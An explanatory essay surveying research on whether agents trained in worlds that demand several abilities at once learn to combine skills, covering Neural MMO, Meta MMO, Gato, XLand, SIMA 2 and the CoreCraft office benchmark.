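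The organisers supplied 1,297 training tasks and tested entries on 63 others, chosen to cover survival, combat, exploration, every skill, every item and trade. The two sets overlap by 22.3% if one compares only the predicates, and by 2.1% if one also compares the arguments (such as which item and what level). The test maps and opponents were also new. Entrants could use the equivalent of eight hours on one A100 graphics processor.

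In the final round, the nine best entries competed in the same games. A team called Takeru completed 25.21% of its tasks and Yao Feng completed 24.88%, and the organisers declared them joint winners. Saidinesh Pola came third with 12.56%, and the baseline completed 6.39%. These rates depend on the other agents in the game. When Takeru's policy controlled all 128 agents, it completed only 17.09% of its tasks, because each agent faced stronger opponents.

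An agent with a single task still has to eat, drink and avoid being killed, so most of these tasks did require several faculties in one episode. But they were not held-out combinations, because the organisers mainly wanted to measure performance on hard goals. For example, agents practised equipping medium-level items and were tested on equipping high-level ones, which is a harder version of the same goal. A low score on such a task may mean that the agent could not combine the abilities it had, or that it never got far enough to acquire them.

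Choe and colleagues also found that ranking 86 submissions by how long their agents lived gave nearly the same order as ranking them by tasks completed, with a correlation of 0.91. The totals are therefore of little use for measuring any other particular faculty. The correlation does not prove that the tasks added nothing to survival, because we would expect better-trained agents to do better at both.

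### What the winners changed

Takeru's entry mostly fixed problems in the baseline. The baseline fed some quantities into the network at very different scales, so Takeru rescaled them all to lie between 0 and 1. To save time, the baseline also ended games once fewer than eight agents were alive, which cut out the late stretches in which an agent might finally complete a hard task. Takeru let the games continue and used 1,280 maps. Larger and more fashionable network designs did not significantly improve results. The team concluded that reward was the bottleneck, because agents made so little progress on the hard tasks that they had almost nothing to learn from.

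The two winners disagreed about how to fix that. Takeru kept an extra reward for causing new kinds of event, such as dealing damage, using an item or trading, and found that it helped across many tasks, especially by teaching agents to use gold. Yao Feng did not find this reward very useful and replaced it with rewards for health, experience, armour, attacks and gold. To encourage specialisation, the experience reward depended on the agent's best skill. Yao Feng also blocked attacks on neutral scripted characters, because such attacks often got the agent killed.

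Takeru and Yao Feng both removed the actions for giving items and gold to other agents. Takeru explained that the competition did not take teamwork into account, and Yao Feng that giving is usually not the best move. Pola gave agents a small bonus for each gift and added a communication channel, and scored half as much, but the entries differed in too many other ways to attribute the lower score to the gifts.

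People made this decision before training began, so it is not quite a case of agents neglecting a faculty. But an agent rewarded only for its own task gains nothing from generosity, so trial and error would probably also have taught the agents not to give, only more slowly. The rules of the world allowed giving, but the winning agents learned nothing about it.

In the 2021 experiment, the reward did not include armour either, yet agents learned to hunt for it because it helped them survive, which the reward measured. So the reward doesn't have to refer to a faculty to train it, but agents must earn more by using the faculty than by doing without it. Even then, they may not learn it. The teams of four in 2021 hardly cooperated, though cooperation would presumably have increased their reward. Agents also have to stumble on the useful behaviour often enough in training to discover that it increases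 their reward.

In 2017, Suarez proposed that agents learn an ability only if their environment requires it. The competitions suggest that this is right, and that what an environment requires depends on the reward and the other agents as well as the rules. On the same map, agents learned to explore widely in a population of 256 but not in a group of four. Agents made only partial use of the trading system when their objective was survival, but a task about the market could make trading indispensable. Adding professions, items and terrain therefore makes a world more complicated but does not necessarily make it require more abilities at once, and a developer who wants agents to learn teamwork has to reward them for it.

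### Small models and small budgets

The 25% score may be low largely because the models were tiny and hardly trained, so it is weak evidence of what agents can learn in such a world. The organisers retrained the top entries on 15 to 22 million steps of experience each, while the 2021 experiments had used up to a billion. Sponsors withdrew 90% of the computing they had promised, and the organisers had to rewrite the evaluation while the contest was running. Takeru wanted to give its agents memory of where resources were, but did not because of limits in the evaluation setup. Another entrant, Mori, found that results depended heavily on the random seed.

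The project's history also supports the sceptic. On a rating scale where the scripted fighter stands at 1,500 and a 100-point lead means a 95% chance of winning, the learned fighter of 2021 rated 1,150. Suarez and colleagues raised its rating to 1,600 by making the training infrastructure more stable, without changing the world. It would be unwise to read any score in Neural MMO as a limit on what agents can learn there.

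However, more compute would not have made giving useful. If anything, an agent trained for longer on an individual reward should ignore more thoroughly whatever that reward leaves out. The compute budget can explain why agents rarely equipped high-level items, which the tasks rewarded and the agents found too hard, but not why they lacked a faculty that no task rewarded.

The scores and budgets do not settle the 2021 argument, because the published experiments lack the comparison it needs. Researchers would have to train some agents with all the game's systems switched on, train others of the same size for the same time on each system separately, and then test both groups in the full world. If the second group did nearly as well, agents would not need multi-faculty training to combine what they know. Neural MMO seems well suited to this experiment because its systems can be switched on or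 off. Suarez and colleagues used these switches in 2021 to study foraging without combat, but did not test whether separately trained skills combine.

### Faster worlds and Suarez's later views

A fair comparison of that kind would take many training runs, and Suarez has since worked on speed. *Meta MMO* (kywch, 2024) announced a faster offshoot from the same group, a collection of separate minigames that a single network learned to play. Suarez then founded a company, PufferAI, around software for fast reinforcement learning, and rewrote the original game in C as Neural MMO 3.

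Suarez (2025), in *PufferLib 2.0*, mentions a training run of 640 billion steps in this new version. It took three days and eight hours on six RTX 4090 gaming cards and amounted to roughly 12,000 years of play. Each card ran about 500 times as many steps per hour as the 2023 entries managed per card. The total play time also exceeds the 10,000 years of tasks that Barnett and colleagues proposed for general agents, though all of it came from one game. Suarez does not give the agents' scores, so the run shows that the budget objection can now be tested but not how the test came out.

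He explains why he cares about speed in the blog posts collected in PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to its settings. One algorithm may look 20% better than another when settings alone can change results threefold, so a fair comparison takes hundreds of runs, which few researchers can manage in a slow environment. He therefore avoids work that introduces slow environments without a very good reason, and thinks the most promising approach is to rerun old research with more experiments in faster environments.

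He still values complex environments. In one of the posts, he writes that the most useful environments for research are either very simple or very complex. He dislikes those in between, such as Atari, because they are too slow for quick checks and too simple to test interesting ideas. PufferAI uses small arcade games for early experiments and keeps Neural MMO as one of its harder tests.

His examples also suggest that he now sees difficulty and breadth as separate. PufferAI built a maze environment that rewards the agent only at the very end, which he calls "ludicrously" sparse. In a post from that backlist, he says that mazes and the number puzzle *2048* are harder than many real-world problems for an agent with no built-in knowledge of them. Yet a maze is nearly a single-skill environment. In the same collection, he calls reward engineering a last resort and prefers a simple reward with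 a curriculum, meaning a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The 2021 experiment took a similar approach, rewarding agents only for staying alive while the other agents supplied the curriculum.

The aim of a single broad policy has become less prominent in his work. PufferAI advertises software that can train "tiny, super-human models in seconds", and offers to build fast environments for customers who need a particular problem solved. This focus on specialized models shows how much one can do with reinforcement learning without building general agents, but it doesn't contradict the 2021 argument about what such agents would need.

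## Meta MMO and Gato: one network trained on many separate games

Meta MMO comes fairly close to comparing joint with separate training, which the other work on Neural MMO does not do. In *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024) used Neural MMO's switches to make seven minigames. They compared generalist networks, each trained on several minigames, with specialists trained on one. Each episode contained only one minigame, but a generalist's training on all its minigames updated the same weights.

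### Interference and transfer

A task's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on that task fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. When tasks share a network, training usually adds their gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently if g₁ · g₂ < 0.

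Suppose a network has only two weights, and the loss gradient is (1, 0) for task A and (−2, 1) for task B. The gradients sum to (−1, 1). Subtracting 0.1 times this sum from the weights lowers B's loss by about 0.3 but raises A's by about 0.1, which is called interference. If the gradients had pointed in similar directions, training on either task would have lowered both losses, which is called transfer.

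Conflict isn't always harmful, since the weaker task can recover in later steps. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other more. They remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, the gradients become (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and the same step size now lowers A's loss by about 0.02 and B's by about 0.1.

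How often tasks interfere seems to depend on the network and the training method. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in small language models but rare in large ones, where gradients from different tasks mostly agree or are nearly at right angles. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds much more interference when language models learn several tasks from example answers than when they learn by reinforcement. Neither result is about game-playing policies trained from random weights. Meta MMO's networks had only 1.7 to 3.3 million parameters, and Choe and colleagues had expected each network to become competent at just one minigame.

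### The minigames

The "full" experiment used three minigames with all of Neural MMO's main systems enabled, including professions and trade. The "mini" experiment used five simpler minigames, including a reduced version of Team Battle.

| Minigame | Experiment | Objective | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Full | Stay alive for 1,024 steps | Every agent for itself |
| Multi-task Training | Full | Complete an assigned task | The 2023 competition's tasks |
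| Team Battle | Both | Be the last team standing | Teams of eight |
| Protect the King | Mini | Be the last team standing | A team is out if its leader dies |
| Race to the Center | Mini | Reach the central tile first | Foraging on the way, no combat |
| King of the Hill | Mini | Seize the central tile and hold it | Foraging and team combat |
| Sandwich | Mini | Defeat all other teams and last 500 steps | Team combat, no foraging |

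Some minigames get harder as the agents improve. In King of the Hill, for example, the time a team must hold the tile can rise from 10 steps to 200.

### Generalists against specialists

Each specialist trained for 100 million steps and each generalist for 400 million, with the generalist's minigame drawn at random for each new episode. An even split would have given the generalist about 133 million steps per minigame in the full experiment and 80 million in the mini one, but the actual shares varied because some episodes last longer. Choe and colleagues therefore saved four copies of each network during training and compared them by how many steps each had trained on the minigame being tested.

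They ranked the copies with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, a player rated R₁ has an expected score against a player rated R₂ of

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

With no draws, this is the chance of winning, which is 50% for equal ratings, 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200. A 100-point lead meant much more on the scale used for the 2021 agents. For each minigame, Choe and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in which several copies controlled different agents. They scored each copy on its agents' progress, with a large bonus for winning, and turned the scores into wins and losses between each pair of copies. An Elo rating measures strength only relative to the other players, so the best of a weak group can still have a high rating.

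In the full experiment, the generalist beat the specialists at Survival and Team Battle despite having less practice at those minigames, and it roughly matched them on the assigned tasks. In the mini experiment, it won four of the five minigames, again with less practice at each, and was about level with the specialist in the fifth, Sandwich. Its margins were largest in Protect the King and King of the Hill, which have harder objectives. Its win in Race to the Center may mean little, because trained agents found the race easy and the result depended largely on where they started.

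Sharing a network did no visible harm, and transfer between the games outweighed any interference. The minigames have the same controls and similar terrain, and an agent may learn basic skills more easily in a simple game than in one where it rarely reaches the goal. In the mini experiment, training the generalist took about 16 hours on one gaming graphics card, compared with about 20 hours for the five specialists combined. But in the full experiment, the generalist took 37 hours, compared with 30 for the three specialists combined.

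However, the generalist had up to four times as much total experience. Choe and colleagues did not train a specialist for 400 million steps on its own minigame, so the results show that practice in related games helps, but not that it helps more than extra practice in the same game.

The agents still failed most of their assigned tasks. The best copy, whether specialist or generalist, completed under 16% of the 63 test tasks, which included reaching level 10 in a profession and making a profit from trade. Takeru's policy completed a similar share, 17%, in the 2023 competition when it controlled every agent. Choe and colleagues had built on that competition's winning solution. The specialist for these tasks did no better than the generalist, so sharing a network can't explain the low score. The opponents were other trained copies, so the tasks became harder as training went on.

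### Spreading out and grouping together

Choe and colleagues noticed that the same policy moved its teams differently in different minigames. In King of the Hill, where agents need food and water, team members spread out to forage because a food tile takes time to regrow. In Sandwich, where agents need neither, each team moved in a tight group to attack and defend together.

The agents may be weighing hunger against safety, or the policy may be switching between two learned routines. The policy's input includes a code that identifies the task and a flag for whether each game system is on. A network could learn to spread its agents out when the food flag is on and group them together when it is off, without comparing the need for food with the danger of being alone. The policy had also trained on both minigames, which differ in other ways. Sandwich has teams of 16 instead of eight, scripted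 attackers, and a deadly fog that pushes everyone towards the centre.

Agents may still truly combine skills within King of the Hill, since a team that forages too widely could lose the hill and a team that never forages will starve. One could test this by changing the amount of food or the distance to the nearest enemy while leaving the flags unchanged. A team that weighs foraging against holding the hill should stay together when food is plentiful nearby, and take more risks to forage as its supplies run down. Choe and colleagues published replays but did not run this test. Even if the agents passed, they would be showing a combination of skills they had already practised.

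### Gato and its held-out tasks

DeepMind's Gato was the best-known early attempt to share one network across very different tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, 3D navigation, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted all the data, including button presses and the forces on a robot's joints, into a single token format, so the network could learn every task by predicting the next token. Gato learned to act by imitating examples, most of which came from specialist agents trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

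Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert's score. Earlier systems had mostly used the same network design for many tasks but trained separate weights for each, so this was strong evidence that a single set of weights could perform many separate tasks. It didn't show that Gato could use skills from one task in another, because captioning a picture never affected what it did in an Atari game.

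Gato's generality also came with weaker performance on Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51. Interference between tasks may have contributed to this gap, but the Atari network also had more training and more capacity for each game, because Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data.

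Reed and colleagues held out four tasks from training to test Gato on them. They had hoped it could learn a new task from a demonstration placed in its input, but the input was too short to hold a useful one. Instead they trained a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, further on demonstrations of each new task and compared it with networks that had seen less earlier data or none.

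The results differed greatly between tasks. Training on everything helped most with swinging up a pole on a cart and with a robot assembly task. On the assembly task, earlier training on only images and text was worse than no earlier training. For gathering apples in a 3D world, earlier training on other tasks from the same platform worked about as well as training on all the data. In Atari boxing, a network starting from random weights seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the data.

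In a test on a real robot, Gato had to stack blue blocks on green ones after learning to stack red on blue. After further training that included 500 human demonstrations of the new task, it succeeded 60% of the time, against 0.5% for a network trained only on that task. Earlier training helped a lot, but blue on green was not a held-out combination, because Gato had seen it in the demonstrations.

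### Larger collections since 2025

More recent agents transfer better but still need practice on most new tasks. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained an agent called Newt on 200 tasks by reinforcement learning, starting from a few demonstrations of each. The tasks included walking, handling objects and arcade games, and came with written instructions. On 20 unseen tasks, where scores could not exceed 1, Newt averaged 0.192 before any practice and 0.868 after 100,000 steps. A network that started untrained averaged 0.013 and 0.480 at the same points.

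One of Hansen and colleagues' tests comes closer to the question of recombining skills. When an instruction told Newt to push an object whose name it had not seen in training, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. When they replaced the name with "cube", which was wrong but familiar, success rose to 21%. The same change lowered success at picking objects up from 10.5% to zero. The pushing result shows that an agent can have a usable skill and fail to apply it because of one unfamiliar word, though the test doesn't use a held-out combination, since the word was new.

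In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler agent, MR.Q, on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. MR.Q's network learns to predict what will happen next, but the agent does not plan ahead. They credit learning to predict with reducing instability. On 28 held-out tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 before practice and 0.62 after 200,000 steps, while Newt scored 0.09 and 0.55. Both agents had trained for a tenth as long as Newt did in the original experiment.

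In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used the widest collection of games, training a policy to imitate 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 of them. They chose videos that display the player's controller so that they could recover the button presses. They then trained the policy further on 30 hours of a held-out 3D role-playing game and compared it with a network trained on those 30 hours alone. In relative terms, the earlier training raised success by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and only 5% in tasks that depended on that game's own mechanics. Skills that many games share transferred well, while those specific to the new game gained little. The policy also receives only one frame at a time and cannot plan far ahead, so it could combine skills only where the current frame was enough to choose the next few moves.

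ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) reports results close to those of human beginners in unseen 3D web games. That is more impressive than a head start in further training, but the agent began as a model trained on images and text, so its practice in separate games can't fully explain the results.

### Leaving out King of the Hill

More games would strengthen the evidence that one network can learn separate games and transfer skills between them, but testing skill composition requires leaving particular games out of training. Meta MMO already has nearly the right games for this test. Race to the Center requires foraging and navigation without combat, Sandwich requires team combat without foraging, and King of the Hill requires foraging, navigation and team combat. Researchers could train one group of agents on the first two minigames and another on King of the Hill for the same total number of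 steps, then compare them at King of the Hill. Choe and colleagues trained the generalist on all three minigames and did not design any minigame as a held-out combination of two others.

For the test to be fair, agents that have only raced to a tile would also need separate practice at holding it. They would also need a usable description of the new objective. The policy identifies each minigame by a code computed from the text of its reward function, and even similar texts get unrelated codes. The code for an unseen minigame would carry no information about its objective, and the agent might fail for that reason alone. If agents with a usable description and good scores on every component still played King of the Hill badly, that would be direct evidence for the 2021 argument.

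## XLand and SIMA: training across many 3D worlds

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran a small version of the missing King of the Hill test in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. They taught agents to follow short instructions such as "lift a pencil" in a simulated 3D room, then gave them instructions that paired a familiar verb with a familiar object for the first time. The agents started from random weights, saw the room in first person and used small actions such as stepping, gripping and turning. Lifting or placing an object took about 50 of these actions.

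### Familiar verbs with familiar objects

Two experiments tested the agent on combinations of actions and objects that were held out of training. In the first, the agent learned to find about 40 objects but to lift only about 30 of them. It then lifted the other dozen, including a helicopter and a vase, almost every time it was asked. In the second, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the others in the right place over 90% of the time.

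Hill and colleagues also varied the training to find out what this success depended on.

| Task | Training condition | Success on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| "Find something that is not a box" | "Not" practised with 6 objects | 40% |
| | With 40 objects | 60% |
| | With 100 objects | 78% |
| Putting an object on the bed | 2D grid, fixed view from above | 40% |
| | 2D grid, view centred on the agent | 60% |
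| | 3D room, first-person view | 63% |
| Choosing an object by colour and shape | One still picture | 80% |
| | Agent moves around the objects | 100% |

The room in the "not" task held two objects, so guessing would score about 50%. Agents that had practised "not" with only six objects scored lower. When told to find something other than a new object, they tended to walk up to that object. Training with a wider variety of objects fixed much of this.

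The putting task had the same logic in the grid and in the 3D room. Hill and colleagues trained agents on the task with three objects and tested them on seven others. Most of the difference between the two worlds disappeared when the grid's view moved with the agent. A further experiment ruled out seeing less of the room as the explanation. Hill and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily divide its experience into reusable pieces when it always appears at the same place in its own view.

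So two worlds can require nearly the same skills and still differ in how well agents recombine them. That complicates the 2021 argument, because a developer could add faculties to a world without improving the view or the variety of objects, and could improve both without adding a faculty. (Agents in Neural MMO already have a view centred on themselves.)

These combinations were also fairly easy. Lifting hardly depends on an object's shape in this simulation, and the agents had practised the same verbs with many other objects, so their training favoured learning verbs and objects separately. An agent that learns about thirst in one world and fighting in another gets no such practice at combining the two.

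### XLand's generated games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment from DeepMind in which algorithms generate both the worlds and the games. A world has floors at different heights, ramps between them, and coloured objects such as spheres, cubes and pyramids. A game gives each player a goal. An agent plays with other agents from the same training process, which help or hinder it depending on how their goals fit together. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player has to see the other, who has to stay out of sight.

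XLand builds each goal from predicates, which here are conditions that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". It joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal:

goal = (φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₃ and φ₄) or …

The agent earns a reward at every step on which its goal is true. Suppose the goal is to hold the purple sphere while seeing its opponent, or to stand near the yellow cube. If the opponent runs off with the sphere, the agent should probably give up on the sphere and go to the cube. DeepMind found that its agents switched between options in this way. The choice resembles the one at the guarded pool, because another player's actions change which option is worth pursuing.

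Many randomly generated games are useless for training because the agent either wins them easily or makes no progress. XLand therefore has the agent play a few trial episodes of each proposed game and compares its scores with those of a simple control policy. It keeps the game if the agent seldom scores highly but usually outscores the control, and the control itself scores poorly. DeepSeek's filter for synthesised tasks serves much the same purpose.

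DeepMind trained agents in generations, with each new generation first learning to imitate the best agent from the previous one. An agent in the final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out games, all of which were impossible for people too. But a complete failure meant earning no reward at all, so an agent that met its goal briefly and then wandered off would not count as failing. The agents also relied heavily on trial and error. When they didn't know how to reach a goal, they often moved objects around until something worked.

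XLand offers better evidence of skill composition than Gato's collection of separate tasks, because its held-out games combine familiar predicates in new ways, and one episode can require navigation, handling objects and dealing with other players. It is also the closest of these game environments to the random mixing that Arora and Goyal assume in their theory of text. Its results support one assumption behind the 2021 argument, that practice with some combinations can prepare an agent for others, but they can't show that agents need such practice, because XLand's agents had it throughout. To test that, DeepMind would have had to train other agents only on single predicates and then give them goals that combined several.

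### Learning a new game's rules over several attempts

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover some of the rules for itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an extended XLand in which objects can change when they touch, and the agent may not know beforehand which ones will. For example, it might have to bring two objects together to make the one it needs. AdA gets several attempts at each task. Its weights stay fixed between attempts, but it remembers earlier ones, so it can experiment on the first and use what it learned on the next.

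DeepMind compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did. AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. The rest could include tasks it did well from the start as well as tasks it never solved, so they shouldn't all count as failures.

AdA has to combine exploring with pursuing a goal, and what it discovers in the first attempt affects how it acts in the second. But it was trained on tasks that required this, as the XLand agent was. Neither agent was built on a language model, so the variety of tasks must explain much of what they could do on new ones. All of the tasks shared the same kinds of objects, controls and physics, though, so the results are little evidence of how an agent would do in a world designed by someone else.

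### SIMA and commercial games

DeepMind's SIMA project used worlds that other people had designed. The first version, announced in 2024, learned to follow hundreds of simple instructions, such as "go to the campfire", across several commercial games and research environments. Its only view of each world was the screen, and it acted through a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model.

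SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games. The games include *Valheim* (hunting and building), *Satisfactory* (building factories) and *Space Engineers* (mining asteroids and building ships). Several of them combine navigation, tool use and resource gathering, so they come closer than mazes or arcade games to worlds that demand multiple abilities at once.

Most of the training data came from people playing the games. Gemini added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of examples, and the team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would not lose what it had already learned. The team then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

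However, the team cut most of the recorded play into short stretches with one instruction each. Many of the tests were also short, and a few allowed only three seconds. An agent can therefore train in a game that requires many abilities and still spend much of its time practising one at a time. Some tests required the agent to complete several instructions in a row, but it received each new instruction only after finishing the last, so it never had to work out the sequence itself.

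### How much SIMA 2 improved

SIMA 2 succeeded at about 65% of tasks in its training games, compared with about 31% for the first version, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent*. It came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. It nearly matched them at interacting with things and managing objects, but was further behind at gathering resources and at combat.

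Hunting a deer in *Valheim* is one of the harder tasks. The hunter usually has to approach from downwind while crouching, attack quickly, and chase the deer if it runs. These skills depend on one another, because a careless approach makes the attack much harder. The SIMA Team attributes the weak combat scores partly to the difficulty of the movements, and people also did much better at combat without a time limit. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether SIMA 2 had trouble combining skills or was just too slow at one of them.

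The team ran a harder test in two games that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*, where the test covered 50 types of task. In each game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first version's. In *Minecraft*, the first version managed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 managed 26 of the 50. SIMA 2's success rate could be lower than 52%, because each task had 15 different starting worlds and the agent may have succeeded in only some of them.

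People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of tasks in *ASKA* and 19% in *Minecraft*. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent's first attempts are approaching those of a human newcomer, but warns against overinterpreting the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

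These tests measure transfer to new worlds. The new games look different and have different menus and rules, but *ASKA* still involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting, as the training games do. An agent could do well by applying each skill separately in an unfamiliar setting.

Some of the less formal demonstrations come closer to testing a held-out combination. SIMA 2 learned to act from instructions in English, but it could also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When given emojis of an axe and a tree, it chopped down a tree. When asked to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red house. In each case, the agent used knowledge from language training to direct a skill it had learned in games. These are selected examples without a success rate, but they suggest that a model can connect abilities acquired at different stages of training.

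After its game training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower in maths and 20% lower on science questions (in relative terms). The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but the game training still interfered with Gemini's other abilities, even though the team had included ordinary training data to prevent this.

SIMA 2 also struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, and it has a short memory because it has to react quickly.

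### Worlds and tasks that models generate

XLand's designers had to write the rules for generating games. By 2023, other researchers were already using models to propose tasks, and some models can now generate the worlds too. In the SIMA Team's experiments, one Gemini model proposed tasks for SIMA 2 based on the current state of a game. Another scored each attempt from video on a scale of 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

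The team first tried this in *ASKA* with a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed them all and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience. The same kind of model supplied both the reward and the final score, so some of this improvement could have come from learning what that kind of model scores highly.

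A separate test reduces that concern. The team let Gemini choose the tasks as well, then manually instructed the trained agent to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Building a shelter requires gathering and crafting first, so this is evidence that the agent can combine skills, although people still chose the steps.

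The team also tested SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces a 3D scene from a description and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could find its way to particular places in photorealistic towns and countryside. Google DeepMind (2025) called this "an unprecedented level of adaptability". But the tests mainly involved navigation, which is only one of the abilities that its training games required.

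In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in generated urban scenes and the team tested it in natural ones. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks. For example, it practised finding a lollipop in a sweet shop and got better at finding a red mushroom outdoors. Generating scenes is a promising way to produce many different training worlds, but so far the results mostly show that practice at finding things in some places helps an agent find things in others.

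Generated worlds also have to last long enough to require several abilities. Genie 4, which Google released to selected testers in October 2026, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life*). An episode of Neural MMO lasts about ten minutes even on a small map. In two minutes, an agent could hardly gather supplies, make something with them and then discover that it should have saved some for later. Food and tools are also a problem in a world that exists only as generated video, because the model has to track them correctly without a game program to keep count.

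Google DeepMind does not seem to have replaced SIMA 2 yet. In November 2026, the menu on its *Genie 4* page still linked to SIMA 2 as the current version.

### The variety of worlds or the pretrained model

SIMA 2's success could come from practising in many different games or from what Gemini already knew, but that knowledge was not enough on its own. Without game training, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the SIMA Team had put considerable effort into the models' instructions. They could probably describe how to chop down a tree, but they could not reliably do it with a keyboard and mouse.

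That comparison shows that game training mattered, but it doesn't show that the variety of games did. Training on a single game might have taught Gemini most of what it needed to know about moving and clicking. To test this, the team would have to train one copy of Gemini on one game and another on ten, with the same total amount of practice, and test both on *ASKA*. The main experiments in *SIMA 2* do not include this test.

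More varied training environments probably explain little of the improvement from the first SIMA to SIMA 2. SIMA 2 added only one environment to training, *Space Engineers*, while the agent itself changed completely. The first version had learned language from scratch, so it understood only words that appeared in its training games, and it could not reason in words before acting. SIMA 2 also had a new stage of reinforcement learning, so the whole gain can't be attributed to its use of Gemini.

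SIMA 2 improved substantially on the first version in both held-out games, *Minecraft* and *ASKA*. Gemini had probably learned a lot about *Minecraft*, because the internet has an enormous amount of material about it. The team chose *ASKA* partly because it was new, released in June 2024. The improvement in both games suggests that SIMA 2 did not depend only on having read about the game. More general knowledge, such as what a campfire looks like, would help in either.

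The best evidence for variety comes from DeepMind's work on the first SIMA in 2024. A single agent trained on many games did better on average than specialists trained on one game each. DeepMind also trained agents on all the games but one, and they did nearly as well in the missing game as an agent trained only on it. Practice in other games therefore helped even before DeepMind built the agent on a language model. But the agents trained on many games also had more data in total, as Meta MMO's generalists did, and the first SIMA already had vision components pretrained on large collections of images. Removing those components made it worse. The experiment therefore supports both explanations, practice in other games and pretraining, but doesn't measure how much each would contribute to SIMA 2.

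A more recent result makes the pretrained model look more important. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four general-purpose agents finished the game in just over 27 hours with only one instruction, to defeat the dragon at the end. They had to find materials, make tools, survive attacks, locate an underground fortress and keep to a plan through thousands of interdependent steps. They died 605 times. No one gave them a plan or assigned them roles, and they were coding agents rather than agents built for *Minecraft*. This is much stronger evidence of several abilities working together than SIMA 2's short tasks provide.

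But the agents in *Minecraft* wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters through an existing software library, so they did not have to interpret a screen or move a mouse in time to hit something. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Gemini 4 is also a much newer model than the one in SIMA 2, so the controls alone can't explain the difference in results.

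The run suggests that an agent with a capable pretrained model and a convenient way to act may not need special training in worlds that demand several abilities at once to act well in them. It is weaker evidence that the agent can combine skills in new ways, because Gemini had very likely learned from guides to finishing *Minecraft*, many of which explain how to gather, craft and fight in the right order.

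## CoreCraft: a simulated company as a training world for language-model agents

Office work is a commercially important setting for the 2021 argument. Someone who answers customers' questions for a shop has to look things up, apply the shop's rules, use several pieces of software and write a clear reply, and a mistake in any one of these can spoil the rest. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company, described in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, to test language models on this kind of work and train them to do it. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30.8% of the tasks.

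### The company and its tools

Corecraft Computers is a fictional online retailer of PC parts. Its database holds over 2,500 entities of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, warranty policies and rules about which parts fit together. The agent has 23 tools. Some search the records, some change them (by processing a return, for example), and one checks whether the parts of a planned PC are compatible. Changes last for the rest of the episode, so if the agent updates a ticket, its later searches return the new version.

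The records are messy, as real ones tend to be. Some timestamps conflict, some entries are incomplete, and a search may cut off its results without warning. GPT-5.2 failed a task that required finding every November order for a product. Its search returned ten orders, the maximum, going back only to 18 November, and it reported these as the full list. The model could search and had information about the limit, but it didn't use that information to guide its search. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 priced a PC by adding up the parts and never checked whether the shop sold the same machine ready-built for less.

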